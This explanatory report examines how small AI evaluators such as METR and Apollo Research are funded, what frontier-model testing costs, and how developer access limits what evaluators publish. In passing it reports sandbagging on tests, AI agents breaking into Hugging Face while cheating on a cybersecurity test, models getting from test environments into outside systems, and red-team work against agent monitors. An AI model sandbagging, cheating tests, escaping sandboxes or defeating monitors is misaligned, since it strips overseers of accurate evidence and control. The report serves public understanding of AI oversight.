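# How small AI evaluators are funded

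## Small AI evaluators and the ways they are paid

An AI evaluator is an organisation that tests artificial intelligence models built by others, or reviews the builders' claims about the models' safety. The companies that build the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are called developers, and their most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving users. Most evaluators are small nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), one of the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), while the leading developers employ thousands of people.

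The developer being tested usually has the most money to pay for an evaluation and the most immediate use for the results. Evaluators have found several ways to manage or avoid relying on developers for funding.

### From access to report

A job normally begins with a contract. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company's testers usually sign a non-disclosure agreement and then receive a model, often an early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through development). For GPT-5, some testers worked with versions with and without the usual safeguards, because a model's refusals can hide what it is able to do. Several could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes on the way to an answer. Signs of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, may appear only there.

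The testers then put questions or staged scenarios to the model and analyse what it does. Some jobs don't involve testing the model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, its staff trained copies to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to test the worst case. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods over several weeks. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

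Evaluators usually have little time to test a model. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four and examined less than it had planned. AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum conditions for outside evaluations, states that independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more.

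After the evaluation, the evaluator writes a report. The developer reviews the draft and usually includes a summary in the system card, the document it publishes alongside a new model. Some evaluators also post the full report on their own websites. Occasionally, an evaluator doesn't reach a verdict. *Scheming research*, a list of tests run by the British evaluator Apollo Research, has an entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in which Apollo declined to give any formal assessment.

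A newer arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outside tester who works inside a developer for a period and is meant to have access close to an employee's. People disagree about how close that access is in practice.

### Why anyone wants outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which several AI developers belong, says outside evaluators can confirm a developer's safety claims, use independent methods, and supply expertise the developer lacks. OpenAI adds that they protect against blind spots. Governments have a somewhat different interest, which is the adoption of AI. Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union jointly produced the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The document treats outside evaluators as crucial if businesses and public bodies are to adopt advanced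 AI with any confidence.

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, objected to a standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

The interests of developers and the public overlap only in part. A developer can get most of what it wants from a private report that catches a problem before launch. The public learns nothing from that report unless somebody publishes it, and would benefit most from the findings that a developer least wants published.

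Evaluators also cannot offer a guarantee. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the settings of a test. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind AEF-1, still counts evaluations among the best evidence available. Whoever pays for an evaluation is therefore buying evidence that may not hold outside the test, and its value to anyone else depends heavily on trust in the evaluators.

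### Five sources of support

Many of the nonprofits depend on donations and grants. A donation supports the organisation as a whole, while a grant is money for a stated purpose, usually without the funder owning or controlling the result. In return, the funder gets progress on a problem it cares about. Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation, invited proposals for research on capability evaluations because it thought them "not on track for the role they are expected to play". Developers had promised to take steps such as pausing if their models crossed certain thresholds of ability, and those promises mean little if nobody can measure the ability accurately.

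A funder can seldom take back a grant halfway through. For this reason, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of twelve African evaluation projects and of joint tests by government institutes, classes grant money as under the evaluator's own control for the funded period. The weakness of grants is that the funder can decline to renew them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient for large-scale testing.

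Developer fees are payments from a developer for testing or reviewing its models. In return, the developer gets evidence for its launch decision, material for its system card and, in many contracts, a say over what the evaluator publishes. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as money or as credit for using its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. Some assessors turn the money down. Even if the fee for the current job doesn't depend on the result, the developer can still give the next job to someone else. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC the worry of an auditor with an unfavourable report to release: "Is my business going to dry up?" Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, an evaluator that relies on fees will tend to have high client concentration, meaning that a few clients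 supply a large share of its income.

Under a government procurement contract, a public body buys specified tests, software or reports at a set price, usually after a tender. It can let the contract lapse, or buy something different next time because ministers or budgets have changed. The evaluator gains a customer with no model of its own to defend, but has to test what the government asks for.

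Venture capital is money that investors put into a company in exchange for shares, which they hope will be worth much more later. Investors often also gain some influence over the company's direction. They cannot normally withdraw money they have already invested, but a company that spends faster than it earns will need another funding round, and they can refuse to join it. Venture capital only postpones the question of who will pay for testing, because the company eventually has to find customers, and AI developers are obvious candidates.

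The last source is in-kind access, meaning free model use, computing credits or unreleased models that a developer gives an evaluator instead of money. The developer gets its product tested without being billed. It can withdraw this support faster than any other kind, by closing an account or leaving the evaluator out of the next release. Adan and colleagues therefore classify a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control.

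### Dependence without payment

METR does not take fees from developers for its evaluations. However, NPR reported that METR has disclosed an incentive to stay on cordial terms with developers, because it works with unreleased models and uses developers' products for free. This incentive can matter even if no one makes a threat. Adan and colleagues cite the scholar Meredith Whittaker's term for the general problem, "structural capture," in which researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might endanger their future access.

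Money from other sources does not solve this, since even a well-funded evaluator cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer provides access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and SecureBio's four days suggest that he is mostly right.

Access also limits what an evaluator can conclude, so even an honest report can leave an important question open. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, cites METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, in which METR warned that its set-up could not reliably detect sandbagging and that it had limited access to information about the model.

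An evaluator that a developer has shut out can still test the public version after release, as any customer could, but this option is becoming less useful. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal testing, before any customer sees it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes him among the evaluators who want to test earlier. If they are right, the models that most need testing are unreleased ones, which only the developer can provide.

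OpenAI's embedded assessments, announced in November 2026, show how closely a company can control its outside evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve or reject members of the outside teams, and can choose which employees they interview. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responded that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

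Some of this caution is reasonable, because unreleased models are valuable and a leak could be dangerous as well as expensive. But the developer decides how cautious to be, and evaluators have to work within that decision regardless of who funds them.

### Who pays and who decides what is published

An evaluator is financially independent of a developer if its income does not come from that developer. It has editorial control if it decides what its report contains and whether to publish it. People often confuse the two, but an evaluator can easily have one without the other.

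Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, sets out the terms of a six-week pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The pilot is due to start in December 2026. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Transluce has editorial control of its report, though OpenAI may see it in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A complete version of the report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce may tell the public if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

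Clauses like these are publication terms, which settle what an evaluator may publish, who reviews the draft and what the reviewer may remove. They vary a good deal. The sample contract language that OpenAI released in 2025 requires a tester to submit any publication for written approval. It also keeps confidential the terms of the agreement and results from any model that is still unreleased on the proposed publication date. Read literally, this means that if testing reveals something alarming about a model and the company never releases that model, the finding stays confidential unless the company agrees to its publication.

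Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's account of its terms for the November 2026 assessments. According to Apollo, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even of evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. This power is narrower than a general right of approval, but readers outside the company can't directly check how OpenAI uses it.

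Adan and colleagues' definition of independent evaluation requires evaluators to be able to use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their infrastructure. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep going over time. An evaluator that is free to publish may still run out of money the following year.

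### Autumn 2026

Until the summer of 2026, this concerned only a few specialists. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got from test environments into the real systems of outside organisations. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee-like access". On 29 September, executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included working with an external auditor or evaluator.

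*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to experts, the companies also stood to gain political influence and please investors ahead of expected stock market listings. Their promises created a sudden demand for evaluators, but Anthropic acknowledged in a post quoted by CNBC that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation." It thought the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. In the meantime, it would directly pay Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already had a joint business group, for embedded evaluation, while METR and other nonprofits discussed pilots at their own expense. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that a group of evaluators responded to such arrangements with an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have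 no other significant business with the companies they assess.

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named its first embedded assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a firm that studies the inner workings of models. By then several American states had begun legislating for licensed private checkers, but most testing was still done under voluntary agreements, each with its own terms.

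### Five organisations and three questions

The evaluators in the table cover most of the range of funding arrangements. METR and Apollo Research have tested OpenAI's models for years, and OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes OpenAI's account of what each examined. OpenAI also named Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, as a tester of o3 in its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Epoch AI, which builds a mathematics test for AI models, got most of its money from Open Philanthropy, according to TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). Apollo has announced a change from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose.

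| Organisation | Legal form | Main payer | Main risks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Donors | Autonomous action; automation of AI research |
| Epoch AI | Nonprofit | Open Philanthropy | General ability, especially in mathematics |
| Apollo Research | Nonprofit becoming a public benefit corporation | Foundations, in its nonprofit years | Deception, scheming and sabotage by models |
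| Irregular | Company | Venture investors | Hacking |
| Vals AI | Company | Venture investors | Performance on industry-specific tasks |

Three questions apply to each small evaluator, and to the public bodies and developers that pay for such work. The first is which risks the evaluator tests. Payers influence this, since a business that wants to know whether a model can do its paperwork will buy a different test from a foundation that is worried about a pandemic. The second is how secure the evaluator's income is, which depends on how much of it comes from a few clients and on runway, the number of months the evaluator can keep operating on its reserves at its present rate of spending. The third is what the evaluator may publish, especially when the findings reflect badly on the developer that gave it the model.

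## What testing a frontier model costs

An evaluator has to pay for researchers, computing, test tasks, human experts whose scores it can compare with a model's, secure systems, legal work and management. Some of these costs arise only when there is a model to test, but others continue every month, so a small evaluator can run short of money soon after losing a source of income.

### What an evaluator pays for

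Published figures on researchers' pay are incomplete. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, flying buttress, reported that Epoch AI had advertised for a project lead at $200,000 a year, apparently for a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models). METR's *Careers* page lists base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs" but gives no amounts.

Developers charge for model use by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, and the cost of running the same test varies widely between models. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives April 2025 estimates for the hardest level of GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks for AI assistants, of $1,265 with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $9 with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Testing on *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark on earth science and natural hazards, cost between $43 and $3,272 per model.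 The most expensive model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, also had the highest score among the models with listed costs. Evaluators looking for dangerous abilities have to test the most capable models, so they can't save money by choosing cheap ones.

Building tasks costs money too. METR once offered outsiders a bounty of $300 for every hour that a professional would need to complete the task they submitted, so an eight-hour task would earn $2,400. It has since paused the scheme indefinitely. Tasks can also become less useful once their solutions are published, because the solutions can enter the training data of later models, which may then reproduce the answers without solving the problems. In September 2026 Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August. Epoch AI (2026) reported at the end of October that 17 of them had solutions.

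Evaluators often need people to attempt the same tasks as a model to know what its score means. METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, a job advertisement, offers $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used only 286 successful human attempts out of about 460. The researchers discarded the rest because the person failed, used forbidden AI tools or had worked on a task outside the study. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* records a $70,000 grant from Open Philanthropy in March 2025, partly for a tournament in which mathematicians would try a sample of Epoch's problems.

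Public prices for secure systems, legal work and management are much rarer, though the work is easy to describe. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe running every attempt in two sealed environments without network access, one for the model to work in and one to check its proof. They gave the model an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Lawyers have to negotiate confidentiality and publication terms with each developer. Managers have to hire staff, and METR pays applicants for work tests and usually for an in-person trial of about two days.

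### Cheaper models, more expensive tests

Testing the best AI models is getting more expensive, even though models at any given level of ability are getting cheaper to use. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks by archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a fixed score fell roughly five- to tenfold each year, while the cost of running the best model at the time rose three- to eighteenfold each year.

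These findings are compatible because better models are often larger and write much longer chains of reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, so the bill is ten times higher. Across all the models in their data, the cost of a benchmark run stayed flat or rose. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, it reached thousands of dollars for some models. They have only 21 price points for that benchmark, and these are consistent with no fall in the price of a fixed score. But they found the same rise in the cost of testing frontier models on a science test and a mathematics test, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on SWE-bench Verified.

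Evaluators have also moved to harder tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) cost about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts by AI agents at tasks such as coding and web browsing, or less than $2 an attempt. *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write advanced mathematics in a form that a computer can check, cost $125,606 for 3,069 attempts, or about $41 each. The comparison shows how much more evaluators now spend to find the limits of the best models, though it doesn't measure inflation because the two benchmarks contain different tasks.

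The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark allows $300 and 72 hours of working time per problem. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each had one attempt at every problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with bigger budgets and different set-ups, and it eventually solved five. The computing for all the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

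Even the smaller figure is probably too low. OpenAI had not yet released Astra or published its prices, so Epoch's software calculated spending at an older model's rates. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much. Adamczewski and Bloom disclose that the attempts that appeared to stop at $300 actually cost $545 to $572. With about 65 such attempts, the run must have used closer to $37,000 of computing. Anyone who tests a model before release can have the same problem, because the developer may not have set prices yet.

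### Why long tasks cost more per result

An attempt at a task usually gives the evaluator one data point, a success or a failure, whether the task takes a minute or a month. Longer tasks take more steps, and the evaluator pays for each one.

In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compared the least computing any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, the two rose roughly in proportion. As a guide, the institute gives thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures climb faster than the measured trend, so they are best read as orders of magnitude. A single run of one of the largest tasks in MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild whole programs, lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.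 Epoch AI notes that many software benchmarks limit spending to around $1 to $10, even for tasks that would take a person weeks.

Failures are especially expensive because an agent that is stuck often continues until it runs out of money or time. In *AutoformBench*, 62% of the spending went on unsuccessful attempts. The 59 tasks that no model solved cost almost $30,000.

An evaluator could cut these losses by stopping attempts earlier, but then it would not know whether the model was unable to do the task or just needed more tokens. AISI estimated that leading models could complete hacking tasks of about two hours 80% of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. An evaluator that can't afford the higher limit will therefore tend to understate how dangerous a model is, which favours the developer even if the evaluator is honest.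 The effect varies by subject, and on a medical benchmark AISI found that extra computing made little difference.

Individual attempts can still be cheap. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the company Irregular, AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. Attempts at a few of Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100. The total grows because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of running every test in Kapoor and colleagues' $40,000 exercise eight times at about $320,000.

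Researchers have shortened simple question-and-answer benchmarks enough to cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200, and the shorter versions still rank models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the largest reduction at a factor of 2 to 3.5, because dropping some tasks doesn't shorten those that remain.

Redwood Research argues in a post that people misread these rising bills. It estimates that leading models cost roughly 3% of what a person would on tasks of the length they complete half the time, and that this share has not risen as the models have improved. This is a good reason to expect that businesses will be able to afford AI labour, but it is less reassuring for an evaluator, which has to pay for the labour and has no use for the work. An evaluator often needs to pay for human labour as well, for comparison. A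 task that takes a person 40 hours would earn its author $12,000 at METR's old bounty rate, and one human attempt would cost $4,000 before any bonus. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

### Illustration: the budget of one pre-release evaluation

The following budget is invented but uses published prices where they exist. Four researchers spend a month testing an unreleased model and two weeks preparing and writing. The month of testing is close to the 20 business days that the AEF-1 standard says evaluations often need. Each researcher earns the $200,000 salary from Epoch's job advertisement. The 25% added for payroll taxes and benefits and the 20% added for security, legal work and management are assumptions.

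The researchers use AISI's average price for hacking tasks and attempt each task eight times. For longer tasks, they copy MirrorCode's leaderboard, which Epoch AI describes as 30 tasks with three runs each, and take the $300 limit from FrontierMath Erdős. They also commission ten new eight-hour tasks and want two usable human results for each, which takes about 32 attempts at the rate in METR's study.

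| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 4 people × 1.5 months, plus 25% | $125,000 |
| Hacking tasks | 100 tasks × 8 attempts × $10 | $8,000 |
| Long agent tasks | 30 tasks × 3 attempts × $300 | $27,000 |
| New tasks | 10 tasks × 8 hours × $300 | $24,000 |
| Human comparison, before bonuses | 32 attempts × 8 hours × $100 | $25,600 |
| Security, legal work and management | 20% of the above | $41,920 |
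| **Total** | | **$251,520** |

Researchers account for half of the total and model use for only about a seventh. If each long attempt cost $2,600, as the large MirrorCode task did, the total would rise to about $500,000, and model use would make up nearly half of it. A developer that offers free access would save the evaluator $35,000 in the first case and $242,000 in the second. As tasks get longer, evaluators therefore find it harder to refuse free access or to manage if they lose it. Long tasks can also take more time than the evaluator has with a model. A 19-day run would not have fitted into the four days that SecureBio had with Astra.

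### Competing with developers for staff

People who can test frontier models could often work for a developer instead, which can offer them shares as well as a salary. Shares are more attractive when a company is about to list on the stock market, as observers expected of OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Nonprofit evaluators have no shares to offer. For-profit evaluators do, but their shares carry the risks of a small business with few customers.

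A small evaluator can try to compete on salary alone, as METR says it does. But if it employs 20 people at $200,000 each and a developer offers them 25% more, matching the offer costs another $1 million a year. An evaluator can also appeal to people who care about its mission or want to publish freely, but it then depends on their willingness to accept lower pay for as long as they stay.

Hiring from developers can also create conflicts of interest. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie point out in Tech Policy Press that former employees usually have to wait before they can sell their shares, so an evaluator might employ someone who could lose money if its report is unfavorable. They also worry about staff who later take jobs at companies they have assessed. An evaluator can keep people with conflicts off particular projects, but in a team of four that may leave nobody with the right skills.

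### Illustration: a 20-person tester loses a payer

A hypothetical evaluator with 20 employees, including managers, would spend $5 million a year on staff, at $200,000 each plus 25%. Six evaluations a year like the one above would add roughly $0.5 million, at about $85,000 each excluding staff and overheads. Adding 20% for security, legal work, offices and other overheads brings annual spending to $6.6 million, or $550,000 a month.

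Suppose the evaluator's income exactly covers these costs and it has $3.3 million in reserve. If all its income stopped, the reserve would last six months. As long as everyone keeps paying, it doesn't touch the reserve.

Suppose an evaluator takes in and spends $550,000 a month and has $3.3 million in reserve. If a payer that supplies 40% of its income leaves, its income falls to $330,000 a month. It then loses $220,000 a month, and the reserve lasts 15 months.

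The reserve lasts fifteen months only if all the other payers stay. If a second payer, worth 30% of the original income, leaves after six months, the remaining reserve lasts only about five months more. This is quite possible with one-year grants, because they all come up for renewal within the 15 months. One-year grants also make it difficult to hire a replacement, because the evaluator is offering a permanent job with only a year of funding.

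The evaluator could cut its spending instead. It might save $0.2 million by doing fewer evaluations, but it still needs its secure systems, lawyers and offices. If those costs stay at $1.1 million, the remaining income pays for only ten of the 20 employees, so an evaluator that lost 40% of its income would have to cut half its staff. Fixed costs like these are harder for small organisations to cover because they have fewer projects to spread them over.

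Fees for individual evaluations would not cover the organisation's spending unless they were much higher than the direct cost. Six evaluations at $250,000 each bring in $1.5 million, less than a quarter of what the organisation spends. To fund itself from fees alone, it would have to charge $1.1 million for each. The difference pays for research into better tests and for keeping a team together between jobs.

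Developers also release models on their own schedules. Two may arrive in one month, leaving the evaluator short of staff, and none in the next three, while it still has to pay everyone. Developers can also suspend the work, as happened with outside cyber testing in 2026. A large consulting firm can move its staff to other clients during these gaps, which a specialist in frontier models can seldom do.

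Cost has already left gaps in what outsiders test. By April 2026, the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had paused evaluations of new models to work on the reliability of its results, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which analysed data from the leaderboard and a second collection of agent tests, found that many combinations of model, benchmark and supporting software were missing because agent evaluations are so expensive. Gundlach and colleagues observe that private firms with more capital, such as Artificial Analysis, have taken over some of the work that academics can't afford. These firms publish only part of what they learn and often don't disclose what the tests cost.

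## METR: donations and no fees from developers

METR accepts no money from AI developers and relies almost entirely on donations. It has raised enough to pay its staff well and plan several years ahead. But it still needs developers to let it use unreleased models, and it has been unusually open about how this dependence affects what it publishes.

### From ARC Evals to $71 million

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years as a researcher. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she thought a neutral outside organisation should be developing evaluations. She had also been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, and expected to argue for safety more effectively from outside. She started alone, under the name ARC Evals, within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). According to METR's *Updates* page, the plan to separate from ARC dates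 from September 2023 and the name METR from that December. By early 2024 METR had 20 employees.

While METR was part of ARC, it shared ARC's donors. Open Philanthropy appears to have recommended about $1.5 million for ARC in 2022, although ARC also did other research. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, for which the companies provided computing credits and some access that the public did not have. The companies made no formal commitment to provide access in future.

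The first large sum came in October 2024 through The Audacious Project, a group of foundations and wealthy donors that choose projects to support together. TED, the nonprofit known for its talks, houses the group, whose members include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* reports that the group raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND. About $17 million of this was for METR.

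ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of METR's 2024 tax filing, lists contributions of $13.6 million, or 99.7% of revenue. The Audacious grant was bigger than that, so at least $3.4 million of it must belong to other years. METR spent $8.2 million, about half of it on pay, and had $5.4 million left over. Its net assets at the end of the year were exactly the same amount, so it started 2024 with nothing in reserve. If METR could have spent all of its net assets, they would have lasted just under eight months at that year's rate of spending. Running METR actually cost slightly more than $8.2 million, because six of the people in the filing also received a total of about $458,000 from a related organisation.

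Late in 2025, METR told donors in its *Progress Report* (2025) that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. In August 2026, METR announced that it had secured commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months to pay for risk assessments, investigations of AI incidents, research on autonomous abilities and several other projects.

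How long $71 million lasts depends on how fast METR grows. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* (2026) reports a staff of around 35 and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. In 2024, METR itself paid nobody named in its tax filing as much as $250,000. If we assume that each of the 35 employees costs $600,000 a year, including a share of computing and other overheads, METR would spend $21 million a year and the money would last a little over three years. However, a commitment is only a promise, and donors may pay it in instalments or attach conditions.

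### What METR refuses and what it accepts

METR does not charge developers for assessments. It says on its *Featured Research* page that it "does not accept compensation for this work", which includes tests of new models, reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports and investigations inside developers. METR also says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, and the UK's AI Security Institute is among its supporters.

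On its *Why donate?* page, METR also rules out donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", which covers money that an employee asks a fund or a friend to give. In an earlier appeal for money, Barnes described METR as open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and that such donations made up less than half of its funding.

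METR loses some of its most likely donors under the stricter rule. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic know the subject well, many of them worry about safety, and they stood to become much richer if their companies went public. But they would have been funding an organisation whose reports could affect the value of their shares.

METR does accept what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers. It uses them for engineering as well as for evaluations and research, so developers subsidise some of its everyday work. Donations could pay for the use of models on public sale, but could not replace access to unreleased ones. Of the 15 evaluations of particular models that METR lists, only three had no company involvement, and all three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba that anyone can download.

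METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in the relevant report. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. Gyges praises METR's candour but argues that an accountant with comparable ties, such as having lived with or dated someone at the client, would normally have to withdraw from an audit. No rule about donations can solve this problem, because few people can test frontier models and many of them have worked together, studied together or shared a house.

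Disclosure also depends on METR's judgement about what outsiders need to know. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), its policy covers information about funding and relationships with developers as well as technical secrets. METR assigns each piece of information to one of six levels, from public to restricted even within the organisation. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since developers would not otherwise share anything, but it means readers cannot check whether METR has disclosed every important conflict of interest.

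### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

METR published its most ambitious assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in May 2026. The report assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without people's knowledge or permission. METR could not have done this with public models, so each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, the model's raw chains of thought and unpublished information about how its staff used and monitored AI. The law firm Neal & Leroy advised METR on structuring the project and negotiating the agreements.

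METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report on the industry. The companies had no right to approve that report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for review and approval. A company with a right of approval can block a damaging report or keep asking for changes until it is harmless. The company seldom needs to do either, because an evaluator that knows the company has this power is likely to write more cautiously from the start.

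However, the companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note. It does state in the report that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers have to take METR's word for this, though a false statement could damage its reputation.

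A company could also withdraw silently, for any reason, before it approved the release of its information. This may matter more than the redactions. If a fifth company had joined the pilot, seen an alarming private report about itself and left, the public report would have looked the same as if that company had never taken part. There is no evidence that this happened, but readers could not have known if it had. The companies that stay to the end are also likely to be those with the least to hide, so the published picture of the industry may be too favourable.

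METR had little choice but to offer companies some way to withdraw without being named. No law obliged them to take part, and a company that could not leave quietly might have refused to join. If METR had insisted on naming any company that withdrew, it might have had fewer than four to report on. It in effect made this concession to secure their participation, although none of them was a client.

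### The claims that METR left out

METR says that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. The silent exit was one result. Another was METR's "relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions. METR also tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies' abilities or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that had little bearing on its main conclusions.

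Some of this is ordinary editing, since a careful author often drops a claim that is hard to defend and beside the point, whoever it concerns. But METR attributes the omissions to its relationships with the companies, and it doesn't mention dropping any weak claims that flattered them. If an evaluator requires stronger evidence for criticism than for praise, its report will lean in the developers' favour even when every sentence is true.

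Avoiding comparisons does more to limit how readers can use the report. A customer, a regulator or a job applicant would like to know which of the four companies takes the most care, but they can't learn this from an industry-wide report with anonymous incidents. Such a report also reduces the pressure on the worst company to improve, since nobody outside knows which one it is.

METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that it hid anything that would have changed them. Its admission is still the best evidence in this field that an evaluator can restrain itself even when the companies it evaluates don't pay it. METR had no contract to lose, but it wanted the same companies to take part again and tentatively planned a second exercise for late 2026. Its desire for continued access created an incentive similar to that of fees, though probably weaker, because its salaries did not depend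 on the companies' goodwill.

Access can depend on personal contacts. One finding in the report came from a separate project in which a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, trying to defeat the systems that monitor its AI agents. The project began because an Anthropic employee suggested it. An evaluator known for embarrassing the companies it works with would presumably receive fewer such suggestions.

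METR's readers know about these compromises only because METR disclosed them. Most evaluators publish nothing comparable, so it would be unfair to conclude that METR is more compromised than they are. Drawing that conclusion could also discourage other evaluators from making similar disclosures.

### One week of the Hugging Face incident

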